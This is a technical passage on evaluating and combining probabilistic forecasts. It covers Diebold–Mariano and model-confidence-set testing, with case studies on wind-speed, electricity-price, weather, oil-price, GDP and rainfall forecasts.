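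Near-duplicate forecasts cause a different problem for equal weights, which count the same information twice. Suppose four forecasts have errors with variance 1, ignoring the unpredictable part of the outcome. The first two errors are uncorrelated, and the last two are almost identical and have a correlation of 0.5 with each of the first two. Averaging all four gives a variance of about 0.62, while averaging only the first two gives 0.50. Elliott and Liao prove that, among forecasts with equal error variances, no negative correlations and no negative ideal weights, the worst cases for the simple average have this form. In these cases, it is best to discard some forecasts and average the rest.

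Missing forecasts distort comparisons when component models skip different cases. A model that forecasts only in calm weeks might average a score of 5, where lower is better, while a model that covers every week scores 4 in calm weeks and 20 in stormy ones. If half the weeks are stormy, the second model averages 12, although it was better in the weeks they shared. Ray and colleagues therefore compare each pair of models on shared forecasts only. They take the ratio of the two average scores, combine each model's ratios in a geometric mean, and scale the result so that a simple baseline has a value of 1.

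If a component is missing on a given day, a pool can rescale the other weights to sum to one. Weights of 0.3 and 0.2 become 0.6 and 0.4 when a component with weight 0.5 is missing. Rescaling does not work for a regression with free coefficients, because its intercept corrects for the particular set of components used to fit it. The forecaster can fit a separate regression for each set of components that is often available, or use the equal-weight average of the available components on days when one is missing.

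Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, combine point forecasts from a group whose members change over time. Their method pulls the weights towards prior weights based on past performance, which do not require a shared track record. It also gives less weight to forecasts far from the current consensus, which can penalize a forecaster who knows something the others do not, though a good past record partly offsets this.

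When conditions change, a wider choice of components can help more than faster refitting. Wang and colleagues point out that combining models that adapt at different speeds softens the effect of a sudden break. A break can also produce absurd forecasts. After a one-off spike in reported deaths in Ohio in February 2021, Covid-19 models' forecasts differed by orders of magnitude. If five components forecast 90, 95, 100, 110 and 10,000 deaths, their mean is 2,079 and their median is 100. The US Covid-19 Forecast Hub had switched from means to medians in July 2020, taking the median of the components' quantiles at each probability level.

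## Testing whether the combination beats its best component

A combination can beat its best component on a test set by luck, and this becomes more likely as the forecaster tries more combinations. It can also win because the rival was weak. The following procedure guards against both problems:

1. Before looking at the test data, name the combination, the score and the rivals.
2. Score them all on the same held-out cases.
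3. In each case, subtract the combination's score from the rival's, so that positive differences favour the combination.
4. Report the average difference as a percentage of the rival's average score, with a margin of error that allows for dependence between neighbouring cases.
5. Check which quantile levels and which parts of the test period produce the gain.

### Choosing the rivals

The "best component" can mean the one with the lowest error on past data, which the forecaster could have used, or the one with the lowest error on the test set, which nobody could have identified in advance. To help explain any improvement over the best component, the combination can also be compared with the same regression using only one component as input and with the equal-weight average. The scores below are invented for an example in which the combination has an average CRPS of 0.66.

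| Rival | Rival's CRPS | Gain | What a win shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component with the lowest error on past data | 0.80 | 17.5% | Combining beats the single forecast that the forecaster would have used |
| Component with the lowest error on the test set | 0.78 | 15% | Even hindsight would not have found a better component |
| Best regression on one component alone | 0.70 | 6% | The other components add something |
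| Equal-weight average | 0.72 | 8% | The regression improves on simple averaging |

In this example, a regression on one component lowers the CRPS from 0.80 to 0.70 by correcting that component's bias and spread. Using the other components lowers it by only a further 0.04. If a study reported only the first row, the whole gain would seem to come from combining.

There is a similar doubt about the last row, because the regression may have beaten the equal-weight average only by correcting the average's spread. A stronger benchmark is a regression with that average as its only input. If the full regression beat this benchmark, that would show that separate coefficients for each component are useful.

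A forecast can look good because it is compared with a weak benchmark. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, reproduce an earlier evaluation of the US Survey of Professional Forecasters' predictions of output growth from 1985 to 2007. One quarter ahead, the survey's root mean squared error was 23% lower than that of a forecast of no change, with a p-value of 0.001. (The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the two forecasts were equally accurate.) The survey's error was only 7.5% lower than that of an autoregression, which predicts growth from its own past values, and the p-value was 0.44.

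### How selection distorts the comparison

Picking the best component on the test set makes that component look better than it is, because its score partly reflects good luck on those cases. Suppose four components each have an expected CRPS of 0.60, and their averages over 100 test days each have a standard error of 0.05. If these averages have pairwise correlations of 0.5, the lowest will typically be about 0.564. A combination with an expected CRPS of 0.57 is 5% better than every component, but on average it will score slightly worse than the one selected this way. Beating the selected component is therefore strong evidence for a combination, and losing to it narrowly is only weak evidence against one.

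Picking the best combination on the test set makes it look better than it is. Suppose a forecaster tries 20 combinations, all with an expected CRPS of 0.60, and their average scores on the test set have pairwise correlations of 0.9. The best of them will typically score about 0.57, so it will appear 5% better than it is.

The simplest remedy is to choose the combination on validation data and evaluate only that one on the test set. If the search has already used the test set, the significance test must account for the search. White's 2000 reality check tests whether the best of many alternatives beats a baseline by more than luck would explain. Bauer (2025) explains in *Evaluating financial tail risk forecasts* that Hansen's 2005 version divides each difference by its standard error, which makes the test more powerful and less sensitive to irrelevant alternatives.

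This matters most when only a few of many candidates win. In *Combining expert forecasts*, Genre, Kenny and colleagues (2013) tried principal components, trimmed means, performance-based weights, least squares and Bayesian shrinkage on the European Central Bank's survey of forecasters. Only a few schemes beat equal weights for output growth and unemployment, and with so many candidates, chance alone could produce a few winners. An ECB working paper (2010) from the same project checks how sensitive its results are to this "data-snooping bias".

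### Paired differences and relative improvement

Stormy weeks are hard for every model, so the scores of two forecasts tend to rise and fall together. Taking the difference case by case removes the shared part. If s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations of the two series of scores and ρ is their correlation, then

variance of the difference = s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂

If both standard deviations are 0.5 and the correlation is 0.9, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.22. Its average over 100 independent days has a standard error of 0.022. An analyst who treated the two series as uncorrelated would calculate a standard error of 0.071 and might miss a real gain.

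The relative improvement, or skill score, is 1 minus the ratio of the combination's average score to the rival's. It should be calculated from the two averages, not by averaging daily ratios. Suppose the rival scores 0.1 and 2.0 on two days and the combination scores 0.2 and 1.0. The combination's average score is 43% lower, but the average of the two daily ratios is 1.25, which makes it look 25% worse. Percentages are meaningless for log scores because their zero point depends on the unit of measurement, so for log scores one reports the difference between the averages instead.

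A block bootstrap estimates the percentage's margin of error. The analyst randomly draws blocks of, say, ten consecutive test days, with replacement, until the sample has as many days as the original test set. The sample includes both forecasts' scores for each day drawn. The analyst recomputes the percentage from this sample and repeats the procedure several thousand times. The middle 95% of the resulting percentages form an approximate 95% interval.

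### The Diebold–Mariano test

Diebold and Mariano proposed the standard significance test for such differences in 1995. Hansen and Timmermann (2015) describe it as essentially a robust t-statistic. It uses only the scores, so it works for point forecasts and distributions alike, and *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) sets it out for the average of any proper score. With n test cases and an average difference d̄, the statistic is

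DM = √n × d̄ / σ̂, where σ̂² = γ₀ + 2(w₁γ₁ + w₂γ₂ + …)

Here γ₀ is the variance of the differences, γⱼ is the covariance between differences j cases apart, and the weights wⱼ determine how many of these covariances are included. If the expected difference is zero, the statistic approximately follows a standard Normal distribution in large samples, so a value beyond ±1.96 is significant at the 5% level.

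Suppose the average gain over 100 days is 0.03 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.12. If we ignore dependence, the statistic is 10 × 0.03/0.12 = 2.5. If differences one day apart have a correlation of 0.4 and those two days apart have a correlation of 0.2, σ̂² is 2.2 times as large with full weights. Because 100 dependent days contain less information than 100 independent ones, the statistic falls to 1.69, which is no longer significant.

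Some dependence is unavoidable at longer horizons. Four-day-ahead forecasts issued on Monday and Tuesday share three days of unforeseen weather, so errors up to three days apart can be correlated even when the forecasts are ideal. For forecasts h steps ahead, Diebold and Mariano therefore counted h − 1 covariances with full weight. Their estimator misses any longer dependence and can produce a negative variance. Bartlett weights, which decline steadily to zero as the cases get further apart, rule out a negative variance.

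The number of covariances to include is harder to choose. Including too few misses some of the dependence, while including too many makes σ̂ unreliable. "Fixed-smoothing" methods include many covariances and raise the critical value to allow for the noise in σ̂. With 100 test days, the rule Shin and Schor use by default gives a bandwidth of 13, with a critical value of about 2.35 instead of 1.96. A simpler method divides the 100 days into five blocks and applies an ordinary t-test to the five block averages, with a critical value of 2.78.

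Shin and Schor simulated pairs of equally accurate forecasts and counted how often each method wrongly found a difference at the 5% level. These are the percentages for 75 test cases:

| Method | 1 step ahead | 3 steps ahead | 12 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original test | 4.7 | 6.1 | 16.0 |
| Bartlett weights, small bandwidth, Normal critical value | 5.9 | 8.7 | 12.7 |
| Bartlett weights, large bandwidth, Normal critical value | 9.9 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
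| Bartlett weights, large bandwidth, adjusted critical value | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.2 |
| Five block averages | 5.5 | 4.7 | 4.5 |

The third and fourth rows use the same statistic, so the adjusted critical value accounts for the whole improvement. It also does not reduce power, after allowing for the other methods' false alarms. But power was low for every method. In one design with 75 one-step forecasts, the adjusted test detected a real difference only 13% of the time. With 1,000 cases it did so 81% of the time, compared with 57% for five block averages.

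The choice of test method can reverse the conclusion. For the survey's current-quarter growth forecasts from 2007 to 2016, a test set of 40 quarters, the original test against a no-change forecast gives a statistic of 2.79, which is clearly significant. Bartlett weights with a large bandwidth give 2.26, which is below the adjusted critical value of about 2.64. Shin and Schor recommend trusting the adjusted test in such cases and suggest repeating it over a range of bandwidths. In this example, the difference is significant only at the three smallest bandwidths.

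Chen and Lai (2026), in *Self-normalized tests for multistep conditional predictive ability*, avoid choosing a bandwidth by dividing the average difference by a quantity computed from the running total of the differences.

### When the test misleads

The Diebold–Mariano statistic is higher when gains are steadier. As *Quantifying the Risk-Return Tradeoff in Forecasting* (2026) points out, two models with the same average gain can have different statistics because one model's gains are more variable or more persistent. Unusually large gains and losses both raise σ̂, so the test does not distinguish between them.

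Coroneo and Iacone (2024), in *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence*, show that the test loses power as score differences become more persistent, and that beyond some point it often rejects equal accuracy when the forecasts are equally accurate. The problem is common with naive rivals. A forecast that always predicts 2% inflation can be wrong in the same direction for years, so its score differences from a better forecast change slowly. It can therefore be harder to show that a good forecast beats a poor rival than that it beats a nearly equal one. In Coroneo and Iacone's euro area example, the test found no significant difference between an autoregression and two naive forecasts, although the autoregression was more accurate at short horizons.

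Extreme score differences can also make the test unreliable. *Heavy Tails and Predictive Ability Testing* (Frederiksen, Matsui and Pedersen, 2026) studies score differences with infinite variance, which can arise with financial data. In its simulations, a nominal 5% test rejected a true hypothesis of equal accuracy up to 70% of the time, and more data did not help. Squared error is especially vulnerable because it can have infinite variance even when the forecast errors do not, whereas pinball loss grows only in proportion to the error.

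Their remedy is subsampling: they recompute the statistic on many shorter stretches of the test period and take the critical values from those results. They applied both methods to risk forecasts for emerging-market currencies. Under the standard test, one volatility model appeared to beat all nine competitors. With subsampling, they could no longer reject the hypothesis that simple rolling-window forecasts were as good as those from the more sophisticated models.

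A regression on one component is a special case of a regression on all of them, which complicates comparing the two. If the extra components are useless, the two fitted models become almost identical as the training data grow. Both d̄ and σ̂ then shrink towards zero, and the Normal approximation can fail. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, add a random perturbation to both parts of the statistic so that the test works whether or not the models overlap.

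Bauer distinguishes comparing models at their ideal parameter values from comparing them at the values estimated from the available data. A regression on four components might win the first comparison but lose the second because 350 days are too few to estimate its coefficients accurately. Someone choosing a forecast for next month needs the second comparison. This fits the argument in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later* that the Diebold–Mariano test was meant for comparing forecasts, not models.

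### Separate levels and subperiods

A combination can improve the centre of the distribution but worsen the tails, and an average CRPS can mask this. Average pinball losses at a few levels, such as 5%, 50% and 95%, will usually show it, but estimating them reliably in the far tails requires a long test period.

Suppose wind speeds follow forecast A's distribution, so the true 99% quantile is 10.33. A rival forecast of 10.05 is too low. The rival's pinball loss is lower by 0.0027 on every day with a wind below 10.05, but higher by 0.27 on a day with a wind above 10.33. In 13% of 100-day test periods, the wind never exceeds 10.05, so the rival has the lower loss every day, even though its forecast is wrong.

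Bauer finds the same pattern in simulated financial risk forecasts at the 1% and 2.5% levels. With test periods of up to two years, the tests seldom detected models that underestimated the risk, and some significant results favoured the worse model.

A plot of the running total of the differences is a good way to start examining subperiods. A steady rise means that the combination gained throughout, and a single jump means that a few days decided the result. A standard test assesses only the average over the whole sample, but there are also formal tests for subperiods. *Forecasting Inflation with Microdata* (2026) describes a scan test that searches many intervals, some as short as six months, for periods in which one forecast did better. The test's critical value accounts for the size of the search, because an analyst who checks enough intervals will almost always find one that seems to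 favor a forecast.

A split by weather should use the forecast wind speed, not the observed one, so that the score stays proper.

### The model confidence set

Twenty forecasts form 190 pairs. If all were equally good, about nine or ten pairs would still differ significantly at the 5% level. The model confidence set, which Hansen and co-authors introduced in 2011, replaces the pairwise tests with one procedure:

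1. Start with all the forecasts.
2. Compute how far each forecast's average score lies above the average of the group, and divide by the standard error.
3. Compare the largest of these values with those that a bootstrap produces when all forecasts are equally good.
4. If it is too large, remove that forecast and return to step 2. Otherwise stop.

The remaining forecasts form the set. At a confidence level of 90%, the set should contain the best forecast, or every forecast tied for best, in at least 90% of large test samples. If the combination and the best component both remain, the data do not show which is better. Being in the set also does not prove that a forecast is good, since a set that still contains 18 of the 20 forecasts mainly shows that the test period was too short.

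These guarantees assume a fixed test period and stable expected differences. *Sequential model confidence sets* (Arnold, Gavrilopoulos and colleagues, 2024) uses CRPS to compare 49 simulated forecasters, only one of whom issues the true distribution. When the researchers recomputed the original 90% model confidence set as outcomes arrived, it retained the best forecaster only about 80% of the time.

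### Comparisons that continue over time

Forecasters who monitor a live system want to check the result every week and stop when it is clear. Ordinary tests do not allow this, because a 5% test repeated at ten equally spaced points finds a false difference about 19% of the time.

Sequential tests solve the problem by accumulating evidence case by case. One such test scales the score differences d to lie between −½ and ½, with positive values favouring the combination. It starts with a value of 1 and multiplies it by 1 + ½d after each case. If the combination has no expected advantage in any case, the probability that this value ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often one checks. If d is 0.1 in every case, the value reaches 20 after 62 cases. If d alternates between 0.4 and −0.2, its average is the same, but the value takes 75 cases to reach 20.

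Crossing the threshold shows only that the combination was expected to do better in at least some cases. In *Comparing Sequential Forecasters*, Choe and Ramdas (2021) say that the test in *Valid sequential inference on probability forecast performance* (2021) has the same limitation. They instead test whether one forecaster is better on average and construct confidence intervals that remain valid at every point in time. In one example, they compared forecasts from the website FiveThirtyEight with betting odds on 25,165 baseball games. From about the 10,000th game, the intervals indicated that the odds had been more accurate on average.

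The distinction affects which forecasts stay in the set. In another simulation by Arnold and colleagues, one forecaster is ideal from Monday to Saturday and slightly worse than some others on Sundays. A test that requires superiority every day should eventually exclude this forecaster, while a test of average performance should keep it. A third version lets the best forecaster change, which suits combinations that adapt over time. In an application to wind gusts, some methods left the set and later returned.

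These tests need bounded score differences. The difference in CRPS between two given forecasts is bounded because their scores grow at the same rate when the outcome is far from both, but differences in log scores are generally unbounded. The protection also makes the tests conservative. In the simulation with 49 forecasters, the sequential set never excluded the best forecaster in 1,000 runs, but it still contained 8.4 forecasters on average after 1,000 outcomes.

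### The wind-speed experiment in full

Pegoraro and Beraha refitted each of their four Prophet models on a rolling window of 365 days, so only 456 of the 821 days have forecasts. They fitted a separate quantile-function regression on each model's forecasts and a fifth on all four models' forecasts together, then compared the five regressions on the last 100 days.

The table shows the average squared Wasserstein distance between the predicted and observed distributions. The last column is the standard deviation divided by √100.

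| Inputs to the regression | Mean squared error | Standard deviation across days | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Prophet | 1.22 | 1.32 | 0.13 |
| Prophet with temperature | 1.19 | 1.26 | 0.13 |
| Prophet with yearly seasonality | 1.15 | 1.07 | 0.11 |
| Prophet with both | 1.24 | 1.23 | 0.12 |
| All four | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.08 |

The preprint labels both the second and fourth results R2. The order of the columns shows that the fourth should be R4. The journal version by Pegoraro and Beraha has the same error.

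The regression on all four models has an error 0.29 (25%) lower than the best regression on a single model. The percentage is this large partly because the errors are squared. After taking square roots, the error is 0.93 for the four-model regression and 1.07 for the single-model one, a reduction of 14%.

The regression on all four models had an error between 25% and 31% lower than each of the four single-model regressions, so the improvement does not depend on which one is used for comparison. The regression on the seasonal model had the lowest test-set error of the four, and choosing it for that reason favours the single model in the comparison. The four single-model errors lie within 0.09 of each other, which is less than the standard error of any of them, so their order is weak evidence of which is better.

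The ± figures in the original table, 1.15 ± 1.07 and 0.86 ± 0.82, do not show that the difference is negligible. The caption describes them as one standard deviation, so they measure how much the error varied from day to day, not how uncertain the average is. If the days are independent, the standard errors of the two averages are about 0.11 and 0.08.

Whether a difference of 0.29 is significant depends on two correlations that Pegoraro and Beraha do not report. One is the correlation ρ between the two regressions' errors on the same day. The other is the correlation φ between the error differences on neighbouring days. If the dependence fades geometrically with time, it multiplies the variance of the average by (1 + φ)/(1 − φ). The Diebold–Mariano statistic is then:

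| Correlation ρ between the two errors | Standard error of the difference if φ = 0 | Statistic, φ = 0 | Statistic, φ = 0.3 | Statistic, φ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.135 | 2.15 | 1.58 | 1.24 |
| 0.5 | 0.097 | 2.99 | 2.19 | 1.73 |
| 0.8 | 0.064 | 4.51 | 3.31 | 2.60 |

With a critical value of 2.35, the result is significant throughout the last row but nowhere in the first. The two errors are probably highly correlated, because forecasts of the daily average contain little information about how wind varies within the day, so an unusual pattern would raise both. But weather often persists for several days, so φ is probably above zero. The gain is therefore likely to be more than luck, but its size is uncertain. With ρ = 0.5 and independent days, an approximate 95% interval for the reduction is 10% to 38%. The experiment's code is public, so anyone who reruns it could replace these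 assumptions with the actual daily errors.

The experiment did not test the raw component forecasts. The comparison would have been unfair because they predict the daily average, while the target is the distribution of the day's readings. Suppose those readings follow a Normal distribution with mean 8 and standard deviation 2. A model that correctly predicts an average of 8, with a standard deviation of 0.5 for its uncertainty, has a squared distance of (2 − 0.5)² = 2.25. This is worse than every average squared distance in the table, even though the model predicted the daily average very well. The single-model regressions provide a fairer comparison because they first convert each forecast to the right kind of distribution.

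For the same reason, a fair test of averaging or stacking would combine the outputs of the four single-model regressions. Pegoraro and Beraha report neither. The error of the equal-weight average would equal the mean of the four errors, 1.20, minus the average squared distance of the four predictions from their average. Simple averaging would match the full regression if that squared distance averaged 0.34. Another option would be to average the four Prophet forecasts first and regress on that average, which would take about a quarter as many coefficients as the full regression. Without these comparisons, the experiment shows that four inputs were better than one, but not that they needed separate coefficient surfaces.

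It also covers only one test period. The record starts on 31 December 2017, so if it has no gaps, the last 100 days run from 22 December 2019 to 30 March 2020. The training data contain those months only once, and the test contains no summer or autumn. Starting the test after 200 days and refitting every week would have given 256 test days over more than eight months. It is also unclear which temperature two of the Prophet models used. If it was measured on the day of the forecast, those models had information that a real forecaster would not have had.

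Pegoraro and Beraha suggest that combining helped because some models predict light winds better and others predict other conditions better. Comparing the models' errors on days with low and high forecast winds would test this directly. They also infer from the large coefficients in the lower tail that this tail was the hardest part of the distribution to predict. Errors at separate quantile levels would be better evidence than the coefficients, because the components are so similar.

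## What published comparisons have found

Few published studies report a combination's margin over both its best component and an equal-weight average of the same components. Studies report the margin over the best component more often, but the equal-weight average is often missing or combines different models. The published evidence for combining forecasts is therefore stronger than the evidence for estimating the weights.

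### British electricity prices

*Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* scores QRA on all 8,759 hourly prices of 2025, using the weekly timetable described earlier. QRA here combines three models. The first is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), a neural network that reads its inputs in time order. The second is a quantile regression forest, which finds past hours with similar conditions and takes its quantiles from their prices, so it cannot forecast a price above the highest in its training window. The third is LEAR-QRA, a standard benchmark that fits a linear model of past prices on three window lengths and turns the three point forecasts into quantiles.

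The study also tests conformal prediction, which adjusts the ends of new forecast intervals according to how far recent outcomes fell inside or outside earlier ones. It applies this method to the LSTM alone, using errors from the latest 60 days and the same correction for every hour of the day. The figures in the table are in pounds per megawatt-hour, except for coverage.

| Forecast | CRPS | Coverage of 90% interval | Mean width | Interval score | Coverage when the price exceeded £200 |
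|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 5.59 | 89.5% | 32.5 | 51.2 | 12% |
| Quantile regression forest | 5.85 | 91.7% | 36.6 | 47.8 | 71% |
| LEAR-QRA | 6.52 | 89.3% | 37.4 | 71.2 | 6% |
| LSTM with conformal correction | – | 90.0% | 34.1 | 51.7 | 19% |
| QRA of LSTM and forest | 5.23 | 89.3% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 65% |
| QRA of all three | 5.14 | 90.0% | 32.8 | 44.1 | 65% |

The 21% reduction in CRPS highlighted in the paper's introduction is relative to LEAR-QRA, the weakest component. Relative to the LSTM, the reduction is 8%. The LSTM is a fair benchmark because it was the best component in the validation period as well as the test year, so a forecaster could have chosen it in advance. A one-sided Diebold–Mariano test of the 8% reduction gives a p-value of 0.011, which corresponds to a 95% interval of roughly 1% to 15%. For the two-model combination, the p-value is 0.041, or 0.08 in a two-sided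 test.

At each of the eleven quantile levels, the three-model combination's pinball loss is 6–9% lower than that of the best component at that level. The combination also has the lowest CRPS in 8 of the 12 months and at 18 of the 24 delivery hours.

The last column of the table is easy to misread because it includes only hours selected by their observed price. About 440 of the year's prices would lie above even a perfectly calibrated 90% interval, and many of those would be among the highest. Coverage of 90% is therefore the wrong target for the 52 hours above £200. The pinball loss at the 95% level avoids this problem because it uses every hour. It is 1.39 for the LSTM, 1.22 for the forest and 1.15 for the combination, which supports the claim that the forest improves the LSTM's upper tail.

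Conformal correction brought the LSTM's coverage to exactly 90% but made its interval score slightly worse. The correction is the same for every hour, so it cannot widen the interval only when a spike is likely. The comparison with QRA is uneven because the conformal method used one component and QRA used three. The conformal result is more useful as a substitute for regression on one component alone, which was missing from the comparison. Since correcting the LSTM's outer quantiles by a constant did not improve its intervals, QRA's better intervals probably come from the other components.

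The study does not report a score for an equal-weight average. Because pinball loss is convex, averaging the three models' quantiles equally would have given a CRPS of at most 5.99, the mean of their scores, and possibly much lower. In the two-model combination, the LSTM's coefficients ranged from 0.33 to 0.76 and the forest's from 0.37 to 0.73. Both ranges are centred near 0.5, so an equal-weight average of the two models might have scored close to QRA.

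### Earlier electricity forecasts

QRA became a standard method in electricity price forecasting after the Global Energy Forecasting Competition of 2014, where the top two teams in the price contest used versions of it. *Tail reliability in probabilistic electricity price forecasts* summarizes several later comparisons, whose results were mixed.

On British prices from 2010 to 2012, Maciejowska, Nowotarski and Weron found that ordinary QRA had a 90% interval score of 25.40, 8% lower than the 27.66 of a single autoregressive benchmark. Replacing the point forecasts with a few principal components lowered the score by only another 1%, to 25.11. In South Australia, a QRA of forecast distributions had a lower pinball loss than every forecast it combined at every level tested, but its intervals still contained too few outcomes.

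Two other results are less favourable. On Nordic prices from the second half of 2013, nominal 90% intervals from QRA contained 80.9% of the outcomes, while conformal intervals contained about 90%. On Irish day-ahead prices, an average of quantile-regression and conformal intervals had an interval score of 38.37, against 38.43 for the best single method. This 0.2% improvement is too small to matter in practice.

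### Subseasonal weather

Forecasts for two weeks to two months ahead are hard because today's weather gives little information about the weather that far ahead. *A barycenter-based approach for the multi-model ensembling of subseasonal forecasts* (Le Coz, Tantet and colleagues, 2026) combines models from the European ECMWF, the American NCEP, and the Canadian and Korean weather services to forecast weekly temperature, wind speed and the height of the 500-hectopascal pressure level over Europe. The test covers 90 start dates in seven winters, and the main results are for the third and fourth weeks ahead.

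Both combinations weight the models equally. One is a linear pool, which pools the draws from all models. The other is a Wasserstein barycenter, which for a single week would be the quantile average. Here it covers four weeks jointly, so the researchers approximate it by shifting and stretching each model's draws to a shared mean and covariance, then pooling them.

Both combinations have a better average CRPS than each of the four individual models for all three variables. The gain over ECMWF, the best individual model for temperature and wind, is significant for wind but not for temperature. For the pressure level, the gain is significant over all four models. The sizes of the gains appear only in charts.

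The tests may overstate significance because they treat the 90 dates as independent. The forecasts start about a week apart, so consecutive forecasts of weeks 3 and 4 share a week of weather. Part of the gain also comes from having more draws. If draws are independent and come from the true distribution, the expected CRPS of a sample of M draws is 1 + 1/M times that of the true distribution. Going from ECMWF's 51 draws to the pool's roughly 150 would then lower the CRPS by about 1% even if the other models added no new information.

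The two combinations have similar average scores, but the barycenter beats a historical forecast, based on the previous 30 years, significantly more often. Both reduce the number of very bad forecasts. For wind speed, the share of their forecasts with a CRPS more than twice that of the historical forecast is almost half of ECMWF's share.

Le Coz and colleagues combined four models, two or three of which, depending on the week, had a worse wind CRPS than the historical forecast, but adding these to the skilful ones still helped. Without ECMWF, the other three models together scored about as well as ECMWF alone. Le Coz and colleagues fitted weights by minimizing the average CRPS and found no significant improvement over equal weights. They suggest that less than ten years of data may be too little to find stable weights.

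### Oil prices

*Forecasting Oil Prices Across the Distribution* (Bjørnland, Hardy and Korobilis, 2026) combines two models of the real oil price. The quantile model has a separate equation for each quantile and is good at predicting price falls. The volatility model lets the size of shocks change over time and does better in the upper tail. The test covers 2008 to early 2025, with forecasts one to twelve months ahead. The paper scores only the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles, so it reports no CRPS.

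The combinations differ in how they set the weight on the quantile model. One uses equal weights, another sets the weight from the two models' pinball losses over the past 50 months, and a third uses the weight that would have minimized the combined forecast's loss over the past 75 months. The table shows pinball loss as a multiple of the volatility model's loss, averaged over the eight horizons for which the paper lists results. In these results, both models use an index of macroeconomic uncertainty as a predictor.

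| Quantile level | Quantile model alone | Equal weights | Weights from past losses | Optimized weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.79 |
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 90% | 1.29 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.05 |

At the 10% level, optimized weights lower the loss by 8% compared with equal weights, mostly by moving weight to the quantile model, but by only 2% compared with the quantile model alone. At the 90% level, optimized weights are 4% worse than equal weights and 5% worse than the volatility model alone. Weights based on past losses perform almost the same as equal weights, because two losses of similar size always produce weights near one half.

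Equal weights do not beat the better component at any of the three levels in this table, but they are never far behind it. The quantile model alone is 29% worse than the other component in the upper tail. With a different predictor, an index of expected financial uncertainty, equal weights lower the average loss at the 90% level by 3% relative to the volatility model. The best weight for that quantile is near one half at most of the longer horizons, so the combination beats both components there.

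The paper recommends fixed weights of 0.4 to 0.5 on the quantile model, based on a plot of the scores for every weight from 0 to 1, apparently over the evaluation period, so the results for 0.4 partly reflect hindsight. The distortion is probably small, because equal weights require no search and score almost the same. Both adaptive schemes use only outcomes known at the forecast date. The results tables contain no significance tests, and many of the differences are only 1–3%.

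Oil prices also show why past performance can mislead. Bjørnland and colleagues compare the quantile model with a no-change forecast during three price collapses. When forecasting twelve months ahead with the financial uncertainty index, the quantile model had a pinball loss at the 10% level that was 61% lower in the 2008 crisis and 56% lower in the 2014–2016 collapse, but 93% higher in the 2020 pandemic.

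### US economic growth

In *Quantile combination*, a working paper from Norway's central bank, Aastveit, ter Ellen and Mantoan (2024) report by far the largest improvement over equal weights. They forecast US GDP growth with nine quantile regressions, each using past growth and one other predictor, such as building permits or financial conditions. At each of 17 quantile levels from 10% to 90%, they give more weight to models with lower past quantile scores. They then fit a smooth distribution to the combined quantiles.

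The rivals are linear pools with equal weights, log-score weights and Bayesian model averaging. The main test runs from 1995 to 2019, and a second version extends it to 2023. The paper reports the rivals' results as ratios, from which the following CRPS values can be calculated:

| Combination | One quarter ahead, to 2019 | One year ahead, to 2019 | One quarter ahead, to 2023 | One year ahead, to 2023 |
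|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantile regressions, weights vary by level | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Linear models, equal weights | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Linear models, log-score weights | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Linear models, Bayesian model averaging | 0.41 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

One quarter ahead, the new combination's CRPS is 59% lower than that of equal weights in the shorter sample and 46% lower in the longer one. One year ahead, it is 31% lower in the longer sample, and the difference is no longer significant. These figures do not measure the benefit of the weights alone, because the competing methods combine linear models instead of the nine quantile regressions. The paper does not include an equal-weight average of the quantile regressions, which would have separated the effect of the weights from that of the component models. It also tabulates no scores for the single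 models, so the margin over the best one is unknown.

The three linear pools allow a cleaner comparison because they share their components. Up to 2019, log-score weights lower the CRPS by 35–39% compared with equal weights, and Bayesian model averaging lowers it by 40–42%. This is a clear and surprisingly large exception to the forecast combination puzzle. An equal-weight pool cannot score worse than the average of its components, so the linear models' average CRPS must have been at least 0.68. Some of them must have been far worse than the best, although all nine used past growth. When a pool contains forecasts that poor, almost any sensible weighting will beat equal weights.

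The level-specific weights look unstable. For forecasts one quarter ahead, the consumer-sentiment model's weight at the 10% level at the end of the sample is 0.09 when the outcome is the second official estimate of GDP, but 0.79 when it is the latest revised data. If weights were inversely proportional to average scores, a weight of 0.79 would require the model's score to be about one-thirtieth of the other models' scores.

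The weighting formula is a likelier explanation. It appears to add up the reciprocals of individual quarterly scores, so a model that is almost exactly right in one quarter receives a very large weight. Suppose one model has scores of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.001, and another scores 0.1 every time. The first has the worse (higher) average, 0.33, but it receives 97% of the weight because its reciprocals sum to 1,004 and the second model's sum to 30. Taking the reciprocal of the average score would avoid the problem. Aastveit and colleagues report that the combined forecast still beats the linear pools with each version of the GDP data, which suggests that its accuracy does not depend much on these weights.

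### Satellite rainfall and neural networks

Stacking by quantile regression has also been useful outside time-series forecasting. *Combinations of distributional regression algorithms with application in uncertainty estimation* (Papacharalampous, Tyralis and colleagues, 2025) estimates monthly rainfall in the United States from satellite data and elevation, with measurements from rain gauges at 1,421 locations as the outcomes. The four component models pair each of two model types with each of two rainfall distributions, both of which allow a positive probability of no rain. The paper compares 17 methods, including single models, simple averages and regressions of the outcome on the component quantiles.

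Stacking had a lower pinball loss than the single models at most quantile levels, and its ranking varied less across levels. Simple averages also ranked consistently, but less so than stacking, while single models occasionally ranked near the bottom. A forecaster who needs the whole distribution may value this consistency more than a small gain at one level.

The fitting procedure may make the components look slightly better than they are. It splits the training cases at random, then fits the components on one part and the combination on the other. Rainfall at two nearby gauges in the same month is similar, so a random split can put almost the same case in both parts. The procedure then refits the components on all the training data but keeps the combination's old coefficients, which suit components trained on less data.

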